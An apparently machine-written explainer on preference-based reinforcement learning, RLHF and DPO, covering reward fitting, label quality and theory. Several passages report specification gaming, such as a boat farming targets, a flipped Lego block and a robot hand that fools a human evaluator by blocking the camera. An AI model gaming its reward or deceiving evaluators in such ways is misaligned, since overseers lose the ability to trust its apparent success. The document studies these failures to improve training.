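# Preference-based reinforcement learning without a written reward, and how to check the quality of the preferences

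## Learning from comparisons instead of a written reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system from judgements that one behaviour is better than another. A person looks at many pairs of attempts at a task and picks the better one in each, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to behave more like the attempts people picked. Researchers in robotics and game playing developed the method in the early 2010s, and developers of language models later adopted it to make their systems' answers more helpful and less harmful. Nobody has to define good behaviour in numbers, but the outcome depends on who made the judgements, what they judged, and what instructions they were given.

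### What a written reward does

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system moves through a series of situations, called states, and takes an action in each. It chooses actions using a policy, which is now usually a neural network. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The learning algorithm runs the policy, adds up the rewards, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected total. Later rewards usually count for less, so the algorithm maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is between 0 and 1. The rewards are the algorithm's only information about the goal of the task.

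*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes how a written reward went wrong in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the point of the game is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the race well enough and used it as the reward. The trained policy circled an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

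A policy can score well on a written reward without doing the intended task, and fixing the reward by adding conditions is laborious. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the policy flipped the block over. (A reply below the LessWrong copy corrects this, saying that the policy earned a fixed bonus for grasping the block once its bottom face was more than 3 cm up.) To prevent this, the designer has to add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and that its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block, and it is easy to forget one of these conditions. A stronger algorithm is more likely to find the gap, so careful specification matters more as algorithms improve.

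Sometimes there is no sensible number to use as a reward. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a medical treatment problem in which researchers scored the patient's death at −60, though it is unclear why it should be −60 rather than −600. According to Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, an infinitely negative score breaks the standard algorithms, so somebody has to pick an arbitrary finite one, and small changes in such values can produce very different behaviour. Many researchers never face this difficulty because the usual benchmarks come with a reward function. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that in real applications it becomes a major factor in whether a project succeeds.

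### Recognising what one cannot define

Anyone who looks at the Lego table can see whether the red block sits on the blue one, without a list of conditions about faces and heights that most people could not write. Krakovna and colleagues note that it is often easier to evaluate an outcome than to specify it. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of such evaluation might have kept the boat from going in circles.

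People can also teach a system without a written reward by demonstrating the task, but some robots have many joints and bodies quite unlike ours, which makes them very hard for people to steer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore wanted a method for tasks in which people can only recognise the right behaviour. For example, it is unclear what formula would reward a simulated robot for doing a backflip, but a viewer can recognise one on sight. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outdo its demonstrator. They also note that people often do not demonstrate what they would want from a machine, as when someone who drives too fast wants a robot taxi to drive cautiously.

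To score attempts consistently out of ten, a person has to keep the same scale in mind across hundreds of them. An attempt that earns a seven on the first morning, when the others are very poor, may earn a three by the end of the week. Choosing between two attempts does not require such a scale. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of robot football, where a corner is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than scores, and just as useful for learning.

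The qualifier "in some domains" matters because a mark carries more information than a choice between two behaviours, and Wirth and colleagues leave open whether people can convey that extra information reliably. One robotics experiment in their survey got better results by combining marks and comparisons. Some pairs also have no right answer. One course of therapy can be better than another on one criterion and worse on a second, and Fürnkranz and colleagues allow for this in their theory, where two behaviours can be incomparable.

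The argument from recognition assumes that the evaluator can see what happened, and recognition can also fail outright when they can't. Krakovna and colleagues describe a grasping task from the 2017 work in which the trained policy held a robot hand between the camera and the object, and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp.

### From robot arms to language models

Most versions of the method run the same loop. The current policy acts, and a program picks two of its behaviours, such as two short video clips or two answers to the same question. A person, called the annotator, says which is better, and this judgement is recorded as a preference label. An algorithm then fits a reward model, a network that gives each behaviour a score, so that the scores predict the labels. The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference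 between their scores. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, using the scores as the reward, and the annotator compares behaviours from the new policy.

How hard the annotator's job is depends on what the pair contains. To compare two single actions, such as two chess moves, the annotator has to foresee where each leads. Wirth and colleagues consider whole sequences of behaviour the easiest to compare, because the annotator can see the outcome. The algorithm's task is then harder, since it must work out which of the many actions led the annotator to prefer the sequence.

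Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Before that, researchers had mostly asked people to give rewards directly or to advise on actions. The applications that Wirth and colleagues collected in 2017 show the scale of early work. One group taught a robot arm to pass a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. Another had users pick the best of five proposed movements for a simulated robot in 35 tasks, such as moving a glass of water past a laptop.

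Comparisons were readily available for chess because experts annotate games with symbols for a slight or decisive advantage. These symbols rank positions without measuring the gap between them. The learned evaluation function came close to a good hand-made one, but the best results required 2.12 million preferences and describing each position with only 15 features. On standard toy problems, 5 to 40 preferences were typically enough.

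In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks, with people judging less than one percent of the policy's experience. Work on language models followed from 2019 onwards, with the model as the policy, the user's prompt as the state, and the answer as the behaviour. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) lists GPT-4 and Claude 3 among the commercial models trained with a reward model in this way. By then most people called the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a term that overlaps considerably with preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues use RLHF for the wider family, which also includes corrections, advice and comments in plain language, and keep "preference-based" for relative judgements such as comparisons and rankings.

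### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Authors describe much of this work as reward-free, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Sometimes "learning without a reward" means only that nobody wrote the reward by hand. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) sets up RLHF as a decision problem with no reward, only states, actions, rules for moving between states and a discount factor γ. It then assumes that a hidden utility, such as the sum of rewards over a clip, underlies each preference label. The designer no longer has to write a reward formula, but the method still has to estimate the values it would have produced from the labels.

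In writing about language models, "reward-free" usually means that there is no separate reward model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), the overview for statisticians and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) all use the term this way. The best-known example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons and so removes one network and one stage of training. DPO still relies on the idea of a score, because its formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, as *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it an advantage that a reward model can be evaluated in isolation, which is no longer possible when a developer drops the model.

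A few methods go further and do without any single score, learned or implied. The reason is easiest to see with three equally large groups of annotators and three answers, a, b and c. Suppose the groups rank them like this:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | a | b | c |
| Two | b | c | a |
| Three | c | a | b |

Each group is consistent, but when the groups are pooled, two thirds of the annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. *REBEL* (2024) explains that no reward model can score a above b, b above c and c above a at once. Wirth and colleagues write that a single utility always exists if every pair is comparable, but this assumes that the comparisons form one consistent order, and the pooled comparisons do not.

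It is hard to say how often such cycles occur in practice. *REBEL* argues that they become much more likely as the number of possible answers grows, and cites the high disagreement among annotators of language-model data as a sign of cycles. Disagreement is weaker evidence than a cycle, since people who share a ranking can still disagree at random. Still, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) is right to call the single reward a strong assumption. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids that assumption by defining the goal by how often people would prefer one policy's answers to another's.

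### Where the specification goes

Under all three meanings, somebody still has to convey what the system should do, but through the choice of pairs, the instructions and the annotators instead of a reward function.

Annotators can only judge differences that the two clips show. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds and chose the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, though this selection rule made results worse on some tasks. In clips that short, a CoastRunners boat smashing through three targets could easily look better than one crossing open water, because the clips wouldn't show that the first boat never finishes the race. Longer clips would show the problem but take more of the annotator's time.

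In the same experiments, contractors read one or two sentences of instructions per task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs. The instructions specify part of what a reward function would, and each contractor decides the rest, such as whether a fast, reckless lap is better than a slow, clean one.

The choice of annotators can by itself determine which answer wins. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tested its method on three populations, each with consistent preferences, mixed in different proportions. In the example above, recruiting enough people from group one to make it the majority removes the cycle. Answer a then beats both of the others, although nobody has changed their mind.

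Judging whether the labels are good is difficult because a file of many thousand choices is much harder to criticize than a written reward. A critic could have read the CoastRunners scoring rule, for example, and asked what it had to do with finishing the race.

Researchers often get round this by simulating the annotator. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two leading algorithms on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. The labels came from artificial teachers, which are programs that compare behaviours according to a known reward function. Some teachers always answered correctly, while others gave the wrong answer one time in ten or chose partly at random. Both algorithms did fairly well with correct labels and often did poorly when labels could be wrong. The artificial errors are cruder than human ones, but the result is still a reason to care about label quality. Lee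 and colleagues could measure the damage only because they had a written reward function for each task, which they did not have for a real person.

A reward model trained on human labels can be tested on labels held back from training. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, warns that high accuracy on this test does not necessarily lead to a well-behaved policy. If the labels themselves are mistaken, a model that predicts them well has learned the mistake. A second annotator would catch some careless errors, but probably not the one caused by the robot hand in front of the camera, because anyone else watching the same picture would also have seen a grasp.

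## Fitting a reward function to comparisons

Even careful, well-informed labels record only choices, but reinforcement learning needs numerical rewards. The standard method infers these rewards by assuming a fixed relation between how much better one behaviour is than another and how often people choose it. This works well enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips. But the method depends heavily on that assumption, and in some tasks even unlimited labels that fit it perfectly don't determine the right policy.

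### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues stored each judgement about two clips, which they called segments, as a pair of weights. A clear choice put all the weight on the preferred clip, and a tie split it evenly. They dropped any pair of clips that the annotator could not compare.

The reward model gives a number to each step, and a segment's score is the sum of its numbers. (A language model's response usually counts as one step.) Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the annotator prefers A to B is

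P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and the chance approaches 100 percent as A pulls ahead. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label adds a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model gives A a 75 percent chance, the loss is 0.29 when the annotator picks A and 1.39 when the annotator picks B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward, and adds that using it does not require believing that human values really are single numbers.

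*Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer A to B equals A's score minus B's. Suppose they prefer A to B 75 percent of the time. The odds are three to one, so A scores ln 3 (about 1.1) above B. If they also prefer B to C 75 percent of the time, B scores ln 3 above C, and A scores 2 ln 3, or ln 9, above C. The model therefore predicts odds of nine to one, meaning that annotators will prefer A to C 90 percent of the time.

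Nobody told the model anything about A and C, which makes this prediction a test of it. If annotators in fact prefer A to C only 60 percent of the time, no set of scores fits. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best compromise gets all three wrong:

| Pair | Observed | Predicted from A–B and B–C | Best fit to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 75% | 62% |
| B over C | 75% | 75% | 62% |
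| A over C | 60% | 90% | 73% |

The compromise still ranks A above B and B above C, so it picks the more popular response in every pair. Its accuracy on new labels is therefore as high as any model's could be, and a developer who checks only accuracy will miss the misfit. To detect it, the developer has to compare predicted and observed percentages, which requires several annotators to label the same pair. An observed 60 percent against a predicted 90 is far too large a difference to be chance with a hundred labels per pair, but it could easily be chance with five.

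### Training the policy on the scores

When reinforcement learning starts from a capable language model, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. The quantity to maximise becomes

average score − β × KL(new policy, reference policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes its own responses than the reference policy did. The number β sets the price of moving. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, describes the purpose as improving quality while preserving the model's language and other abilities. The penalty also limits over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

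The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, the scores are ln 3 for A, 0 for B and −ln 3 for C. If the reference policy gives each response equally often, the new policy with β = 1 gives A 69 percent of the time, B 23 percent and C 8 percent. It gives A 52 percent of the time with β = 2 and 89 percent with β = ½. The sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as the ranking, because the best policy balances higher scores against the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its score.

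### The founding experiments

Christiano and colleagues did not use such a penalty, because their policies started from random behaviour. They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a known reward function, which they hid from the learning algorithm and used afterwards to measure the result. For comparison, they trained some policies on the true reward and others on labels from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

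With 700 human labels per task, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from the program, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. But they were more useful in the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, apparently because people had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

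The games were harder, and people supplied 5,500 labels for each. On BeamRider and Pong, training on the program's labels brought the policy to or near the level reached with the true reward. The policy got there more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout it improved a great deal but never reached that level. Human labels often worked about as well as 40 percent fewer labels from the program. On the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the program's, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and random exploration seldom leads to overtaking.

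The researchers labelled the comparisons themselves for behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to label.

These results are strong evidence that the method can work, but they slightly overstate how well it works. The researchers removed the penalty for large joint forces from the robots' true reward, because nobody can see such forces in a video. The policies therefore only had to match a reward based on what was visible on screen. Each human result also comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs.

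On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, some Pong policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and the policy later reached situations that the labels did not cover.

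The plain Bradley–Terry formula also treats a mistake on an obvious pair as almost impossible, so one careless click can produce a very large loss. If the score gap is 10, a label in the wrong direction gives a loss of about 10, compared with 0.7 when the scores are equal. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the loss from such a label at about 3.

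### What the choices leave open

Adding 100 to every segment's score does not change the gaps between scores or the predicted choices. For a language model, the constant can differ between prompts, because annotators never compare answers to different prompts. *UBP2* (2026) therefore treats the learned reward as one of a class of rewards that predict the same choice in every comparison. This ambiguity is often harmless, because a policy that maximises the score also maximises the score plus 100.

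The sizes of the gaps in reward are harder to learn, because the only evidence for them is how often annotators disagree or change their minds. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing is worth −10, so the gamble is worth taking if winning is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. Annotators who always choose the better outcome will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their labels can't show whether to gamble, however many there are.

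Under Bradley–Terry, the size of a reward gap is inferred from how often annotators choose the option with the lower reward. With a gap of 11, they would choose safety over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons, and with a gap of 9, about once in 8,000. No one will collect enough labels to tell those rates apart. If the same annotators were noisier, so that each gap counted for a tenth as much, they would prefer winning 75 percent and 71 percent of the time, and a few thousand labels could be enough to show the difference. It is odd that noisier annotators would make the gap easier to measure, since a developer would normally want annotators who never waver.

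Wavering helps only if annotators waver more when the options are closer in quality, and random clicks do not depend on how close the options are. Some responses may also be harder to judge than others, so a 60 percent preference may come from two clear responses of similar quality or from two hard-to-judge responses of very different quality. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise choices alone cannot distinguish these cases under its model, in which each response has its own level of noise. Two extra judgements per response, on whether it meets a lower and a higher fixed standard, are enough to distinguish them.

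If the data follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting recovers the true scores given enough comparisons, according to the statistical work that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a version for imperfect fits, in which a loss close to the minimum means that the estimated gaps between scores are close to the true ones. But this holds on average over pairs like those in the data, so it doesn't cover a policy that reaches situations unlike those in the data, as the Pong policies did.

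### Summed reward and regret

So far, a segment's score has been the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people do not judge segments this way. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because only the second contains a penalty, but most viewers would probably prefer the second.

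They propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have certain results, it is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that the best policy would collect from that point on. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 and leave it three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction also cost 2 but leave it seven steps away, for a regret of 4. The summed rewards are equal, so on that model annotators would choose between the two clips by tossing a coin.

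Knox and colleagues prove that if annotators judge by regret, and every possible pair of segments comes up infinitely often, the best-fitting reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. They find three situations in which this fails when annotators judge by summed reward.

The gamble above shows the problem with noiseless labels. Regret avoids the problem because the annotator judges the decision and ignores the luck, so if the gamble is worth taking, the annotator prefers it to the safe action even when it loses.

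**Episodes of varying length.** Adding a constant to every step's reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change what the policy should do. If the robot's −1 per step becomes +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues made all their episodes the same length, partly because the timing of an episode's end reveals information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that this common practice also hides the problem with added constants. In their own tasks, where reaching the goal ends the episode, the summed-reward model performed catastrophically without a special correction.

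**Segments of a single step.** Comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, and a different γ can make a different policy optimal. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language-model work treats each response as a single step. The missing information hardly matters for one question and one answer, because there is no later reward to discount, but it could matter for an assistant whose first answer affects the rest of a long conversation.

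They also collected preferences from people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, using a simulated delivery task on a grid of roads. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the rewards it learned led to policies that served people's preferences better. This was a single task in which an action always had the same result, so the finding may not carry over to dialogue. Judging by regret is also harder for annotators because they must recognise good decisions, which they are less likely to do in a field they don't know. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) nevertheless accepts that, in theory, regret identifies the reward better.

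### How much harder is it than ordinary reinforcement learning?

When the assumptions hold, learning from comparisons need not take more practice in the environment than learning from a written reward. Wang, Liu and Jin prove this in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* by putting an interface between the annotators and an ordinary learning algorithm.

The interface keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a behaviour, the interface checks whether these functions all give roughly the same gap between that behaviour's reward and the reward of a fixed reference behaviour. If they do, it returns that gap without new comparisons. If they don't, annotators compare the two behaviours many times. The interface converts the percentage of comparisons that favour the new behaviour into a gap, as 75 percent became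 ln 3 above, and discards the reward functions that don't fit it. The algorithm then needs as many episodes as it would with a real reward, and the number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how long training lasts.

The proof requires the true reward to belong to a known family of functions and the algorithm to tolerate small errors in the reward. The link function, which turns a gap in scores into a probability of choice (the logistic function in Bradley–Terry), must also be known and must never become too flat. If α is its smallest slope over the possible gaps, the bound on the number of comparisons grows as 1/α².

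Because of that last condition, "small cost" understates how many labels long tasks may need. The logistic curve flattens quickly, so when annotators compare whole behaviours, α shrinks exponentially with episode length. If the largest possible gap is 5, 1/α² is about 23,000. If it is 10, 1/α² is nearly 500 million. These figures come from a worst-case bound, and real tasks may need far fewer labels, but the same flattening made the gamble hard to settle. Annotators could instead compare single steps, where the gaps are small. They would then have to judge a step's immediate reward without regard to what it leads to, which is unnatural for people.

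Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole behaviours for a broad class of tasks. They also show that feedback on whole behaviours can be much less informative than a reward at every step. In some two-step tasks, an algorithm given only the total reward needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward, while an algorithm given each step's reward needs roughly the square of the number of parameters. Fitting the reward first and exploring afterwards can also fail, because the algorithm may get stuck in behaviour that never produces the data needed to correct its reward model. This is a worst case, but it resembles what happened in Pong.

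### Dropping the known link function

Nobody knows the link function for human annotators, and Wang and colleagues show that this can matter even when the fit looks perfect. Suppose people prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 70 percent of the time, 2 to 3 80 percent, and 1 to 3 90.3 percent. Bradley–Terry passes the test from the start of this section, with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different link function, made of straight lines, fits equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let the policy choose between outcome 2 for certain and a gamble with a 61 percent chance of outcome 1 and a 39 percent chance of outcome 3. The Bradley–Terry scores favour the certain outcome, and the other scores favour the gamble. (The printed proof has the two chances the other way round, in which case both sets of scores favour the certain outcome.)

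Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, do not estimate scores. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy and runs the old and new versions, and annotators judge which batch of behaviours is better on average. If most answers favour the new version, the algorithm moves the policy in that direction, and otherwise in the opposite one. The link function only has to be smooth and symmetric, and to rise with the difference in reward. This is consistent with the example above, because the annotators now compare average results over many runs, and so weigh up the gamble themselves. Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be able to do this accurately for large batches. Their guarantee is also weaker, because the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change would improve, even though a much better one may exist.

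They tested it on two simulated robots with simulated judges, using a single pair of behaviours per update. On the HalfCheetah robot, replacing a logistic judge with a linear one lowered the algorithm's average return from 1,589 to 1,542, a difference within the margin of error. An earlier algorithm of theirs, which assumes a logistic judge, fell from 1,734 to 1,346. The standard method with a reward model did very badly with both judges, so its poor results here had little to do with the link function.

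For language models, Kallus shows that the policy can still be determined when the link function is unknown. The score gap between responses A and C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Three outcomes provide only one such sum, and two different link functions can satisfy it. If the data contain triples of responses with gaps of many sizes, the sums determine all the gaps up to a common scale factor. A fixed limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy then makes the policy independent of that factor. The proof assumes that one link function applies to every prompt and that the policy network can represent the best policy. Kallus's experiments, on synthetic data and a language model, are proofs of concept.

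### When comparisons can stand in for a reward

How much one has to assume depends on the task. The fewest assumptions are needed when annotators compare complete behaviours that start from the same situation and have deterministic results, such as a robot's attempts at a backflip. The ranking is then enough to identify the best attempt, whatever the link function or the size of the reward differences between attempts. Annotators still have to rank by one consistent standard. This is impossible if preferences are cyclic, and may also be impossible when the pool includes people who want different things, since *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that pairwise choices cannot be used to identify which kinds of annotator are in the pool.

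The sizes of the reward gaps between options also matter when results depend on chance or when the policy has to balance a better score against staying close to a reference policy. Annotators then have to be unsure in proportion to how close the options are, and the developer has to know the link function or have comparisons rich enough to do without it. If tasks can end early, clips of equal length can't show whether each extra step is good or bad, so the developer has to fix the episode length, determine the value of a step another way, or rely on annotators to judge by regret.

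The comparisons always have to cover the behaviour that the trained policy ends up with, which is hard to arrange in advance because training changes that behaviour. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting labels while the policy learned. A developer who buys one batch of labels and trains on it for months relies on the reward model being right about behaviour that no annotator has compared.

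## Training without a separate reward model

In the standard method, a developer trains a reward model and then a policy, and the policy has to keep producing new responses for the reward model to score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO still assumes that each response has a single score. A smaller family of methods from game theory drops that assumption too.

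### How DPO works

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under the penalised reward,

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(s(y)/β) / Z,

where y is a response, s(y) is its score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Normally one knows the scores and wants the policy, but the equation also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

s(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

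Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because that would mean adding up a term for every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so Z cancels. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B becomes 1/(1 + e^−m), where

m = β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

The loss for a label that favours A is the negative logarithm of that chance. It contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute, so the developer can minimise it by ordinary supervised training on labelled pairs.

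We can check this with the three responses in the earlier example. With β = 1, scores of ln 3, 0 and −ln 3 turned an even reference policy into one that gives A 69 percent of the time and B 23 percent. A's probability rose to 2.08 times its old value, and B's fell to 0.69 times its old value. The first ratio is three times the second, and the log of that factor, ln 3, equals the gap between the scores of A and B.

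In another example, the annotator prefers A in a training pair, and β is again 1. Before training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so m is 0, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles A's probability and halves B's, m rises to ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39, the predicted chance rises to 80 percent and the loss falls to 0.22. Each step raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, in proportion to the predicted chance of the wrong choice. That chance falls from 50 to 20 percent here, so each pair has less influence as the policy learns to order it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

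Developers often use a much smaller β, such as 0.1. The same doubling and halving then brings the predicted chance only to 53 percent. To reach 80 percent, the ratio of A's probability to B's has to grow about a million times. Small changes to the probability of each token, which is a word or part of a word, can produce this growth because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both responses are 200 tokens long, each token of A needs to become only about 3.5 percent more likely and each token of B about 3.4 percent less likely.

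### The reward that remains

The quantity β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is an implicit reward. Anyone who has both models can compute it for any response, including one that no annotator has compared. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every set of scores that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be written in this form for some policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

DPO can therefore express exactly the same preferences as a reward model. Its implicit rewards are also single numbers, so a DPO policy cannot fit the earlier preferences of 75, 75 and 60 percent, which no set of scores fits.

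In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. It matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. These tasks suit DPO because each response is complete in itself.

### The counterpart for robots and other sequential tasks

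A robot chooses a long series of actions, and the results may depend partly on chance. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived a direct method for this case from the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which annotators judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best decisions.

They assume that the best policy keeps some randomness, because it maximises reward plus a bonus, scaled by a number α, for spreading its probability over several actions. An action's advantage measures how much worse the action is than following the best policy from that state. For this kind of policy, the advantage equals α times the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the action. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so a clip's score is

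α × (ln π(a₁ in s₁) + γ ln π(a₂ in s₂) + …),

where a₁ is the action taken in state s₁, and so on. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the gap between two clips' scores into a predicted choice.

Suppose α and γ are both 1. The policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the two in the other clip 0.2 and 0.3. The products are 0.30 and 0.06, so the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 0.30/0.36, or 83 percent. Training adjusts the policy to raise that chance, without needing to estimate future rewards or have the policy act in the environment.

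Action probabilities must add up to one, so the scores avoid a problem with summed rewards, where a constant could be added to every step. Hejna and colleagues also prove that the learned policy is always the best policy for some reward function, however few comparisons there are. This guarantees little about the policy's quality, because a policy that drives into walls is also the best one for some reward function. Their proof that the method finds the right policy assumes unlimited comparisons from annotators who judge by regret.

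They tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with camera images as input. It matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. With denser comparisons, it did better than those methods on five of six tasks. Later work builds on the method, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which learns safe control from fixed data.

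### Fixed data and fresh samples

The DPO loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so when the data are fixed, training can lower the loss while making the preferred response less likely. In the worked pair, A's probability doubled and B's halved. If A's had instead halved and B's had fallen to an eighth of its starting value, m would still be ln 4 and the loss still 0.22, but the lost probability would have moved to responses that no annotator compared. Hejna and colleagues describe the same weakness in contrastive preference learning, where many policies can reach the lowest loss, including some that favour actions absent from the data.

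Training on the same file repeatedly makes this worse. If every label for a pair favours A, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so each pass moves the policy further from the reference. *Proximal Preference Optimization* uses a remedy adapted from PPO, which takes a snapshot of the policy at regular intervals and ignores any gain from changing a response's probability by more than a set fraction of its value in the snapshot. A separate penalty limits the total distance from the reference policy. On three preference datasets, this version equalled or beat DPO and moved away from the reference much less. The largest model tested had one billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the remedy works as well at the scale of commercial systems.

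Fresh samples address the problem more directly. If probability moves to a bad response, that response will soon appear in a new pair and lose. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies on this point. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the coverage and quality of the data did not fully explain why online training does better than training on a fixed file, and identified sampling from the current policy as the deciding factor. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found that updating the response-generating model only every few training steps worked as well as updating it constantly, and much better than training on a fixed file.

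Both findings concern where the responses come from. They do not show that a separate reward model is necessary, because a developer can also use the DPO loss on fresh pairs. There are usually too many of these pairs for people to label, so in practice another model labels them. A developer who wanted to avoid a reward model therefore often still relies on another network to judge responses.

DPO is therefore most likely to match the standard method when the reference policy produced the labelled responses and training stays close to that policy. Rafailov and colleagues designed it for data of that kind. When a public dataset comes from another model, they recommend first training on the preferred responses, so that the reference policy resembles the model that produced the data.

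### Several criteria at once

Developers often want responses to be both helpful and harmless, but the response labeled more helpful can be the one labeled less harmless. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* computes a separate DPO loss from each criterion's labels. The developer chooses a weight for each criterion, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness.

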